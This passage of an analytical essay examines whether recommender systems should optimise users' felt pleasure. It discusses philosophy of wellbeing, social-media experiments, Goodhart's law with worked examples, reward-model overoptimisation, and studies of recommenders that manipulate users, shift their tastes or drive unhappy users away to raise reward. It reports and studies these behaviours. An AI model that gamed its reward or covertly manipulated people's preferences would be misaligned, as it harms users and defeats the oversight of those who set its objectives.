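One reply from defenders of pleasure is that people reject the machine because they dislike upheaval. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he gave them no details about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay, which suggests that attachment to a familiar life explains some of the resistance. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the others chose to give up a satisfactory life for an unknown one.

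Roger Crisp, another philosopher, points out that people who chase pleasure directly often find less of it than people who care about their work and their friends. If so, most people would learn to value achievement for its own sake even if it mattered only for the pleasure it brings. Their reluctance to plug in would then be a useful habit that gives the wrong answer in a bizarre case. This reply is hard to test, and a similar argument could dismiss almost any value, including the value people place on pleasure.

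A defender can also deny that people's choices settle the matter. The man with the toasters chooses badly by his own standards, and people who refuse the machine might be making a mistake too. Whether that is plausible depends on what makes a life go well.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in distinguishing three kinds of theory of wellbeing. Hedonist theories hold that a person's wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Preference-based theories hold that it is getting what one wants, often on the condition that one would still want it if fully informed and thinking clearly. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

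For a hedonist, a perfect valence sensor would measure what matters. A preference theorist would consider its readings useful to people who care about how they feel. On an objective-list theory, pleasure is usually one of several goods, so a recommender would also need to detect whether Mara had learned anything or kept in touch with her friends. Someone would have to write the list, and many users would find it presumptuous for a platform to decide which goods they ought to have.

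Hedonists have a good objection to preference theories. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that she recovers from an illness. If she recovers years later, without his knowledge, he has got what he wanted, but it is odd to say that his own life has gone better. Aiming at pleasant feeling avoids this problem because a person's feelings are always part of their own life. Preference theorists usually reply that only preferences about one's own life count, though it is hard to say exactly which those are.

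For a designer, considered preference has a practical advantage whether or not hedonism is correct, because it lets users choose their own aim. A hedonist can ask the system to maximise pleasure, while someone who would rather understand the news than feel good cannot opt out of a valence target. A hedonist might reply that such people will be less happy if they get their wish, and that may be true. But a company that overrode their wishes would have to be confident that hedonism is correct, which philosophers have disputed for more than two thousand years.

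### What people choose when happiness points the other way

Nozick's machine is an extreme case, but in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about more ordinary decisions. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Each scenario offered two options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, or one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most people said which option they would choose and also which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. A smaller group answered only one of these questions.

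The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they mostly did so in the same direction.

| Scenario (students) | Expected the former to make them happier, but chose the latter | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving money | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

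These figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. If the disagreements came only from careless answers, the two columns should be roughly equal, as they are for the fruit. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

The team also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices, the eleven other factors together explained 21 percent, and all twelve combined explained only 41 percent. A one-point rise in predicted happiness was associated with a 0.46-point rise in the choice score. Sense of purpose came next at 0.12, followed by control over one's life and family happiness at 0.08 each, and social status at 0.06.

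Both sides can use these results. Happiness predicts choices far better than anything else on the list, so a system that aimed at it would often give people what they would have chosen. But happiness and choice agreed least in the scenarios that resembled the students' important decisions, and almost completely in the one about fruit. Choosing a film for the evening is more like choosing fruit than choosing a career, so a valence target may do least harm in entertainment, and more in a feed that shapes what people learn about politics or how much of their youth they spend on a phone.

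A hedonist could say that the students who gave up sleep for money were making a mistake. Some psychologists agree that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as dollars. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that Benjamin and his colleagues came to doubt this. Even well-informed people did not always put happiness first, which suggests that they also wanted other things. According to the same article, Kahneman himself later gave up on happiness.

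The survey is limited evidence here because its choices were hypothetical and its questions mostly concerned happiness with life in general, which is broader than how pleasant a person feels during a film. Asking the same person both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. Among people who answered only one question, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness was still 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 among those who answered both.

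### Sadness, anger and fear

People often seek out unpleasant feelings by watching horror films, listening to sad songs after a break-up or reading news that makes them furious. A recommender that optimises for pleasant feeling would score all of these choices as failures.

The hedonist has a convincing answer in the case of art. A person who cries at *The Salt House* may also feel moved, and a person who screams at a horror film may be having a great time. Felt valence is the pleasantness of the whole state, so a perfect sensor would record the enjoyment along with the tears. Zeng's listeners who chose "sad" and gave sad songs high marks may have enjoyed them. A system with such a sensor could still recommend tragedies, but it would drop any that people admired without enjoying.

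Anger is harder to explain in this way, because people sometimes want it for what it helps them do. In a 2008 experiment by Maya Tamir and colleagues, people who expected to play a confrontational computer game preferred to listen to angry music first, and anger did improve their performance in that game. A hedonist can accept this as trading a few unpleasant minutes for a more pleasant result later.

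A user's unpleasant feeling may benefit someone else, however. A report about a flood might lower Mara's valence for ten minutes and prompt her to send money, which helps a family in a shelter far more than it hurts her. Bentham would have approved, since he wanted to count everyone's pleasure and pain. A recommender that maximises each user's own valence leaves out the family's. Hedonism as a moral theory therefore does not support a system that shields comfortable people from bad news.

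The two sides disagree most sharply about grief. A widower may play the song from his wedding knowing that it will hurt. The hedonist can allow this if the song makes him feel close to his wife, or if facing the loss will help him recover sooner. But if a cheerful playlist would spare him the pain without making him feel worse later, a consistent hedonist has to prefer the playlist. Many people would refuse it because they think that a death like this ought to hurt, and measuring his feelings more accurately would not change their minds.

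### Getting used to things

People adapt to many changes in their lives, so their mood can be a poor measure of how much those changes matter to them. Jason Riis and colleagues showed this in 2005 with 49 people on haemodialysis, a treatment for kidney failure that takes hours several times a week, and 49 healthy people. Both groups carried a small computer that prompted them to report their mood at random times for a week. The team found no sign that the patients were in a worse mood. If pleasant feeling were the only standard, curing their kidney disease would bring little benefit beyond a longer life, yet few patients would turn down a cure.

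The hedonist can reply that the patients may be wrong about how much happier a cure would make them, and that healthy people certainly underestimate how well patients feel. A longer life also contains more pleasure in total. These points don't explain why people seem to value being able to travel, eat freely and plan a week even when it doesn't change their average mood.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related worry that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to take pleasure in small comforts, so that their contentment hides how little they have. This objection also weakens the case for stated preference, because people who expect nothing often stop asking for more. It gives more support to an objective list of what is good for people.

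Adaptation would affect a recommender less dramatically. Kahneman and colleagues describe people who put each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other. After a while, neither hand feels hot or cold. Delightful videos watched regularly might likewise come to feel neutral, and the system would then have to keep finding stronger or newer ones to get the same reward. Mara might still be glad to have the videos and say so if the service asked her.

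### A pleasant film and a good evening

A film also affects how a viewer feels in the hours after it. When Mara first had to choose between the documentary *Otter River* and the drama *The Salt House*, she had seen neither. If the first predictions of her valence were exactly right, she would average 0.6 during the documentary and 0.1 during the drama. Both films last an hour and a half, and she goes to bed two and a half hours after the end.

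*Otter River* is pleasant throughout, but afterwards Mara has nothing much to say about it and drifts around the flat. *The Salt House* is painful for an hour and then very moving. When it ends, she rings her sister, whom she has been meaning to call for weeks, and they talk until late. Multiplying each valence by the number of hours and adding up the results gives the following totals:

| | First hour | Last half-hour | Next 2.5 hours | Total during the film | Total for the evening |
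|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Otter River* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| *The Salt House* | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.40 |

A system that stops measuring when the credits start picks *Otter River* by a wide margin, but *The Salt House* is better over the whole evening. Mara would probably also remember *The Salt House* as the better film, because its peak and its ending average 0.7, compared with 0.6 for *Otter River*.

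None of this refutes hedonism, because the mistake was to add up the pleasure over too short a period. Kahneman and colleagues treat a safari in Kenya and the later evenings spent showing slides and telling stories about it as one long episode, and they would do the same with the film and the phone call. A designer who accepted this point would keep measuring for the rest of the day or week.

Even a perfect sensor measures only the present, so the system has to predict how the evening will go when it chooses the film. *The Salt House* is the better choice only if Mara's valence after the film averages more than 0.4. If her sister doesn't pick up the phone, the otters may well be better. Mara knows that her sister is at home on Thursdays and that they lost their father at sea, but the system may have no data on either. Her stated preference can reflect facts about her life that valence readings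 would take years to reveal, if they revealed them at all.

The problem gets worse over longer periods. Someone who spends a year learning Portuguese may be bored or embarrassed for most of the lessons and then make friends in Lisbon. Adding up their valence over ten years could show that the lessons were worthwhile, but by then the system would have made thousands of other recommendations, and it would be very hard to tell which of them had contributed to the total.

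Adding up moments also raises a philosophical difficulty. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) questions two of the assumptions that Kahneman and colleagues rely on. Time neutrality means that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. Separability means, roughly, that the value of one stretch of time doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Together they imply that a year that begins in misery and ends in joy is as good as the same year in reverse, but most people would much prefer the one that improves.

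The hedonist can point out that real years don't work like that. Someone whose life is improving usually feels hopeful, and someone who has come through a hard time often feels proud, so their readings would already be higher. A fair test of the assumption would compare two imagined years with exactly the same feelings in the opposite order. Some people will still care about the direction, but the example is so artificial that it is hard to know how much weight to give their reaction.

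### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Feeds may not strongly affect how people feel, since people who gave them up felt only slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two large randomised experiments run before the 2020 US election. In each, one group stayed off the platform for six weeks and a control group stayed off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

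Asking people to cut down on social media achieves even less. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four experiments with more than 870 young adults. The mental health of those told to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve. Most of them exceeded the limit, so the experiments show the effect of the instruction better than the effect of using social media less.

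These results make it unlikely that a modest change to a feed would transform anyone's mood. They don't set an upper limit on how much a feed designed to improve mood could help, and such a feed could in principle be better than no feed.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the posts that 1,256 X users saw during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension made no changes for three days, then for a week moved politically hostile posts further down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Short surveys in the feed asked people to rate how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100.

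| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm, excitement | no significant change | no significant change |

Reordering a feed can therefore change how people feel while they use it. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A survey after the experiment found no effect on their emotions over the previous week, so the changes in feeling had either faded or were too small to detect. The survey relied on memory and may have missed effects that a sensor would have detected. But if the improvement lasted only as long as the scrolling, it would add little to a person's happiness over a year.

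In a larger and longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. The study lasted six months, with feeds altered for up to about five. The rankings promoted content such as compassionate posts, reliable news or views that both Republicans and Democrats would find worthwhile. The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, a questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

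None of the five new rankings was designed to affect mood, and they had no detectable effect on wellbeing. In surveys inside the feed, which few people answered, the rankings also did not change how many people agreed that reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and just 3,739 people completed the final survey, so the study could have missed a small effect.

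People did rate their experiences on the platforms worse. An index covering useful learning, meaningful connections and upsetting content fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall. It fell most, by 0.068, under the ranking that added news, but that ranking also reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.044, the largest reduction of the five rankings. Stray and colleagues do not know why it made people's experiences worse, but they point to earlier research in which negative news led to negative emotions.

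If the news did lower people's mood, a recommender that maximised valence would probably have removed it. One that followed considered preferences might have kept it if enough people thought that resenting their neighbours a little less was worth a slightly worse session, but the surveys had no question about that trade-off.

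## How the measurement and the feeling come apart

Even if the hedonist is right that a recommender should maximise felt valence, the system can only work with measured valence, and some ways of raising that number leave people feeling no better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, whose best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law grew out of a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

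*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. The basketball examples in the table come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Form | In basketball | With a valence sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: the highest scores contain the luckiest errors | A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3" | The top song owes part of its score to a loose electrode |
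| Extremal: the usual link breaks at extreme values | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | Sweating goes with mild enjoyment in the laboratory and with terror in a horror film |
| Causal: something moves the measure without moving the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball | Coffee speeds up the pulse |
| Adversarial: other people game the measure | Players lie about their height | Video makers learn what triggers the sensor |

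### The luckiest of a thousand songs

The regressional form is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a service has one valence reading from Mara for each of 1,000 songs, and it replays the song with the highest reading. Each reading has two parts:

measured valence = felt valence + error

Suppose the feeling and the measurement error are independent and normally distributed (they follow bell curves), and measured and felt valence have a correlation of 0.4. This is between the 0.31 in Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions and the 0.51 that Zhang and colleagues found between likes and valence.

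The squared correlation is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from feeling, here 16 percent. If felt valence has a variance of 1 across songs, the readings have a variance of 1/0.16 = 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The error accounts for the other 5.25 of the variance.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, estimate how far the largest of *n* normal values should lie above the average, in standard deviations:

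(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 songs the answer is 3.24, so the top reading should be about 3.24 × 2.5 = 8.1 units above average. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, divides such a score between the goal and the error in proportion to their variances:

expected felt valence = 8.1 × 1 / (1 + 5.25) = 1.3

The other 6.8 units are error. The winning song is about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the readings but should feel only about 1.3 standard deviations better than average. Mara has roughly an 8 percent chance of enjoying it less than a typical song. A larger catalogue gives her a better song, but it also widens the gap between the song's reading and how good it feels to her.

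| Songs to choose from | Top reading (standard deviations above average) | Expected feeling (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

Under these assumptions, the song with the highest reading is still the best choice, as Garrabrant points out. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether selecting on noise belongs under Goodhart's law. The service mainly loses the ability to tell the best songs apart, because among the top 1 percent of readings the correlation between measured and felt valence is only about 0.13.

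Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation among the top scores shrinks towards zero. They show that this can still occur with some dependence between the goal and the error, if the goal varies more than the error. Mara's readings don't meet that condition, so the assumption of independence matters more for them.

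*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, by using Bayesian statistics to correct each score for its noise. If every song has one reading, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. It helps when some songs have more readings than others. A song that Mara has heard once, with a reading of 5, has an expected felt valence of 5 × 0.16 = 0.8. A song she has heard nine times, with an average reading of 2, has one of about 1.3, because averaging nine independent readings cuts the error variance from 5.25 to 0.58.

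Repetition helps only if the errors differ each time. If Mara always hears a song at the gym, exercise may distort all nine readings in the same way.

### When one huge error wins

A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. According to the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above it. A very high reading therefore tends to come from both a pleasant song and a moderate upward error. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, a very high reading usually comes from a single enormous error.

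Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such errors can remove the gain altogether. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal does, then as selection becomes stricter, the goal's expected value falls back to what it would be without selection. But if the error has a light enough tail, stricter selection keeps improving a goal that has no upper limit.

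Suppose one in a hundred of Mara's readings is faulty, which affects the scores of about ten of her 1,000 songs. If every fault adds the same large amount to the score, the winner is the highest-scoring of those ten songs, with an expected felt valence of about 0.6 instead of 1.3. If the faults vary enormously in size, the winner is the song with the biggest fault, and Mara should enjoy it barely more than a song picked at random.

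Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem in the kind of training they study. The headband recommender EE-Motion already bounds its scores with a sigmoid. But the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the songs, so a system that picks the highest single reading would still pick the one with the biggest fault. Bounding helps when the system averages many readings, because no single fault can then dominate the average.

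In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a goal with a fixed range, which is a reasonable description of valence. If the measurement error has one common type of heavy tail, stricter selection at first raises the goal's expected value, then lowers it to what a random choice would give. They estimate that selection can become counterproductive beyond the top 49 percent of options if the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, and beyond the top 14 percent if the correlation is 0.99. Choosing one song in 1,000 to replay is far stricter than either threshold.

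The paper also constructs a worse case, in which the errors average zero at every level of the goal but are most extreme when the goal is lowest. Selecting for high scores then produces worse outcomes than choosing at random. A headband's errors might follow a somewhat similar pattern if people fidget more when upset, since movement disturbs the electrodes.

### Extremes the laboratory never tested

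Noise isn't the only problem, because a model can also be right about ordinary experiences and wrong about unusual ones. Suppose researchers play people mild music and find that those who sweat slightly more also feel slightly better, mainly because the dull songs leave people unmoved. Let *s* be the rise in skin conductance, and suppose the true relationship is

felt valence = 0.6*s* − 0.1*s*²

In the laboratory, *s* runs from 0 to 2. Over that range the straight line 0.4*s* predicts valence to within 0.1, so the researchers might reasonably use it. A film service has much stronger material. A horror film that pushes *s* to 7 would get a predicted valence of 2.8, although its true valence is −0.7.

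The formula is invented, but a real system could make the same mistake. In Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis, fear raised the number of skin conductance responses slightly more than happiness did. A system that uses bodily arousal as a measure of pleasure could therefore show people frightening material, including many who don't enjoy it.

Instruments can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A headband on someone shaking with laughter would have a similar problem.

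### Coffee, exercise and polite smiles

Some things change a sensor's reading without changing how the person feels. Caffeine, for example, can speed up the pulse. If Mara drinks coffee every morning while the service plays the news, a system that treats a fast pulse as pleasure will record the coffee's effect as pleasure from the news. The service could reduce this error by playing the news at random times of day.

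Random timing would not help with an item that directly affects the sensor. In past data, a fast pulse may have accompanied enjoyment because exciting concerts produced both. A workout video raises Mara's pulse whether or not she enjoys it. A learning system can exploit this without understanding sensors, since it only has to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

Smiles recorded by a camera can also reflect politeness rather than enjoyment. If her mother-in-law chose the comedy, Mara may smile through it even though she can't stand it. A system that maximised smiling might learn to recommend whatever people watch in company. It might also favour videos with instructions to smile, which could score well with any audience.

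A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses smiles to argue against treating error as independent noise. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would stop doing so in a world where replicas of people far outnumbered real people, and averaging more readings would not fix that.

If a platform paid video makers according to measured valence, the makers would have good reason to find out which noises, cuts and prompts trigger the sensor. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of behaviour to a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

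### Wanting without liking

A sensor could also respond to the wrong part of the brain's reward system. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but Yvain's blog post *Are wireheads happy?* describes a University of Michigan experiment that separated them in rats. When researchers disabled the circuit for liking, the rats ate just as much of a favourite food but stopped licking their lips, which the researchers used as a sign of pleasure. When they disabled the circuit for wanting, the rats seemed to enjoy the food as much as before but made little effort to get it.

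Yvain gives the example of Pringles. After eating one, a person's urge to eat another rises sharply, although they taste no better than before.

One theory holds that left frontal activity reflects the urge to approach something. If so, EE-Motion's valence index is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking, and craving could be scored as enjoyment. A system that maximised the index might favour cliffhangers, trailers and shopping videos. Its choices could closely resemble those of a system that maximises clicks, because people also click on what they want.

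Timing might help to distinguish craving from pleasure. Craving for the next episode should be strong before it starts, and the pleasure of watching should come during it. A designer could check whether the readings peak while Mara waits or while she watches, although looking forward to an episode can also be pleasant.

### When heavy use counts as happiness

ESMR, the simulated social media recommender, defines happiness partly by the behaviour it is designed to influence, which is a more basic problem than a noisy sensor. Jain and colleagues labelled users "happy" when their use was steady and heavy, and "stressed" after a sharp drop in engagement. By these rules, a person who puts the phone away to spend the day with friends could count as stressed, and a lonely person who watches and comments on videos until three in the morning could count as happy.

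The same behaviour can then count three times towards the reward. For example, a user might move from light, passive use, which is labelled "disappointed", to heavy, steady use.

- The engagement part of the reward rises, because it includes watch time and scrolling.
- The agent collects the recovery bonus, because the label changes from negative to positive.
- The part for features linked to mood also rises, because watch time and scrolling time were among the top three causes of next-day happiness that the team's statistical method identified.

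The user could feel exactly the same throughout, or worse.

The simulation probably helped produce that causal finding. Each simulated user has a fixed profile (casual, engaged or highly active), so those who use the app heavily one day tend to do so the next, and the labels define much of that use as happiness. The same method found that more watch time was a leading cause of next-day *stress*, which a designer could have used to argue for less watching.

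Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy approximations of true emotions, and say they simulated users because large real-world records of emotion and engagement were lacking. Simulation is a sensible way to test software before it affects real people's moods. But having even a few hundred real users rate their own moods would help show how well the labels match what people report feeling, which the simulation can't do.

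### Experiments with over-optimised proxies

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models that are now several generations old. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models, the proxies, to imitate its choices. In one version of the experiment, the team generated *n* answers to a question, picked the one that the proxy scored highest, and took the large model's score for that answer as its true score.

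The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. It followed the curve

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* grows slowly with *n* and measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's ordinary answers. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, halfway to the point where further selection has undone the whole gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best policy would be to choose from about 150 answers, and choosing from 60,000 would lose a third of the benefit.

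Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the training data, because normally distributed noise alone would slow the rise but not reverse it.

The experiment's general result probably applies to sensors, but its exact numbers probably do not. Models that estimate valence are often trained on data from a few dozen people, which suggests that they would be weak proxies. But a film service can choose only from its catalogue, while a chatbot can produce almost any text, so the film service has fewer extreme options to choose from. Systems that generate new music for each listener, such as MindMelody, would not have that protection. The experiment also used a large model in place of human judgement, so its results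 leave out any mismatch between what people choose and what they value.

Kwa and colleagues later tested whether reward models produce the extreme scores that make selection fail. They had a chatbot write 16,000 pieces of text and scored them with a medium-sized reward model. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is reassuring for the chatbot, but it may not hold for sensors, whose electrodes can come loose. Checking that would require repeating the test with sensor readings from people going about their day.

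El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation is closer to a recommender. An algorithm recommends an item, represented by a number, and a simulated user replies that the next number should be higher or lower. They tested 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed in how far they moved the number after each reply. They scored each version twice, once with a measure that underestimated how much past items affect the user's replies and once with a measure that got this effect right.

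The correlation between the two scores was 0.8, twice that for Mara's songs. The version with the highest measured score got 986 on the true goal, less than 2 percent of the best version's 56,539.

The size of that collapse depends partly on a harsh scoring formula, in which an item that misses the user's preference by 0.01 scores about a tenth as much as an exact match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling, but it does show that a high correlation across all the options doesn't guarantee a good result from the top-scoring one.

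### Better and worse proxies

Defenders of valence sensors can fairly reply that engagement and ratings are proxies too. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recalls that early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, an assumption that clickbait exploited. Surveys can ask about value directly, but people tire of them, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. A sensor therefore only has to be better than these alternatives or add something to them.

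Likes are a fairly demanding benchmark for other proxies, because their correlation with feeling is 0.51. Under the same assumptions, the best-scoring of 1,000 songs on a proxy with that correlation should feel about 1.7 standard deviations better than average. For a sensor with a correlation of 0.4, the figure is only 1.3.

A weak sensor can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the other proxies. Averaging two signals that each correlate at 0.4 with felt valence gives a correlation of about 0.53 if their errors are independent, and no improvement if they are identical. A camera and a muscle sensor would both register a polite smile as pleasure. Clicks and a brain signal that tracks craving would both be high for things people want but don't enjoy. A pulse sensor and watch time make a better pair. If Mara falls asleep in front of a series, the service may record six hours of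 viewing, but her pulse could show that she slept through most of it.

It also matters whether people can correct the proxy. Mara can learn to ignore misleading headlines and can give a film she hates one star, but she can't decide to stop sweating. This makes body signals harder to fake, which is an advantage when people rate films out of politeness or habit, but it also means she can't correct a wrong reading through the sensor.

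Researchers can't detect any of these properties from a single correlation across ordinary songs and films. To find out whether a sensor's readings are safe to maximise, they would have to let a system choose the items that score highest, then ask people how those items made them feel.

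## How the system can learn to change the person

A recommender that targets valence is meant to change a person's mood. But it may also earn more reward by changing things nobody asked it to change, such as the person's tastes, how often they feel low, or whether they keep using the service. Accurate sensors wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is how the system raises measured valence.

### When influence becomes manipulation

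Mara might ask for a quiet playlist to calm herself after work. The music influences her, but few people would call that manipulation, because she chose the goal, knows what the music is for and can turn it off.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four elements in existing definitions of manipulation. The table applies them to Mara's playlist and to an invented feed that upsets her so that it can cheer her up.

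| Element | Requested playlist | Feed that upsets her first |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: influencing her raises the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Intent: the influence is systematic, not accidental | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness: she is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | No | Yes |
| Harm: she would have been better off without it | No | Probably |

A process has "intent" in this sense if it works towards an objective, even if it has no mind. Any competent system that targets valence has both the incentive and the intent to influence people, so the two cases differ only in covertness and harm.

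Neither covertness nor harm is a perfect test of manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. Film music works on viewers who don't notice it, and they rarely mind. A person may also know that an app is making them feel guilty and still give in. For harm, Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms that register people unless they opt out. These forms greatly increase registrations by exploiting inertia, so they may do a lot of good while bypassing people's judgement.

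A workable definition of manipulation by a mood-steering recommender is influence that the system exerts because it raises the reward, and that the person would reject if they understood it. The feed meets this definition, but the playlist and the film music do not. The definition depends on what the person would want on reflection, which no valence sensor measures.

### Making someone easier to please

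The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable. He suggested that this pushes people towards extreme political views, because people who hold them click more predictably. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he raises the more general worry that a machine that serves people's preferences may gradually change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

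The argument assumes that what people see affects what they later enjoy, that some tastes bring the system more reward than others, and that the system counts future reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect the second assumption to hold. A service may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

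Suppose Mara loves slow family dramas. The service has few good ones, so her valence averages 0.3 on evenings when she watches them. It has plenty of prank videos, which would give her an average of only 0.1 at first, but 0.5 after ten evenings, once she had acquired a taste for them.

A system that plans one evening ahead always picks the dramas. But over 100 evenings, the dramas give a total reward of 100 × 0.3 = 30, while the pranks give 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.5 = 46. The two totals are equal after twenty evenings. If the evenings go on indefinitely and the system discounts later reward by γ per evening, the pranks give the higher total when γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, or γ is above about 0.93. ESMR, the simulated social media recommender, uses a γ of 0.95 per day.

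A hedonist may see nothing wrong with this, because Mara ends up feeling better. People sometimes change their own tastes on purpose, for example by learning to like olives, but Mara didn't decide to become a fan of prank videos. She might have been appalled by the idea beforehand and still be glad of the change afterwards. Stuart Russell raises this difficulty when he asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035.

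It is probably safer to require Mara's agreement before the system pursues a change in her taste as a strategy, since a system that needs her approval only afterwards can produce that approval itself. The rule can't forbid every change of taste, because then the service could never introduce her to jazz.

The service's own figures wouldn't show that the system had changed a person's preferences. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that a system that serves people's preferences very well looks the same as one that has altered those preferences to suit its objective.

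### Changing who uses the service

A service can also raise its average valence by losing unhappy users. Suppose 80 of its 100 users average 0.5 and the other 20 average −0.5, for an overall average of 0.3. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 0.5 even though nobody feels better.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines changes that an algorithm causes in its own input data by altering its users or driving some of them away. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues would usually regard them as cheating in a news recommender, because the system has changed the task instead of getting better at it.

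An incentive to cheat can exist without affecting a system's behaviour. A learner trained without feedback on the later effects of its choices can't easily learn that driving people away improves its results. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested whether routine changes to the training method could reveal it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One loses half a point now but adds a whole point on the next step. A learner that counts only immediate reward should avoid that action, and the simplest learners did. The team then added a second layer of training, which ran many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to choose the action with the delayed reward. None of them was planning ahead, but the second layer favoured learners whose scores had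 risen because they had chosen that action earlier.

Q-learning, the method ESMR uses, sometimes failed even without the second layer. In three of five runs, it chose the investment 80 to 90 percent of the time, although the team had set the weight on future reward to zero. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to invest just as the payoff from its previous investment arrived, and it credited that payoff to the new investment.

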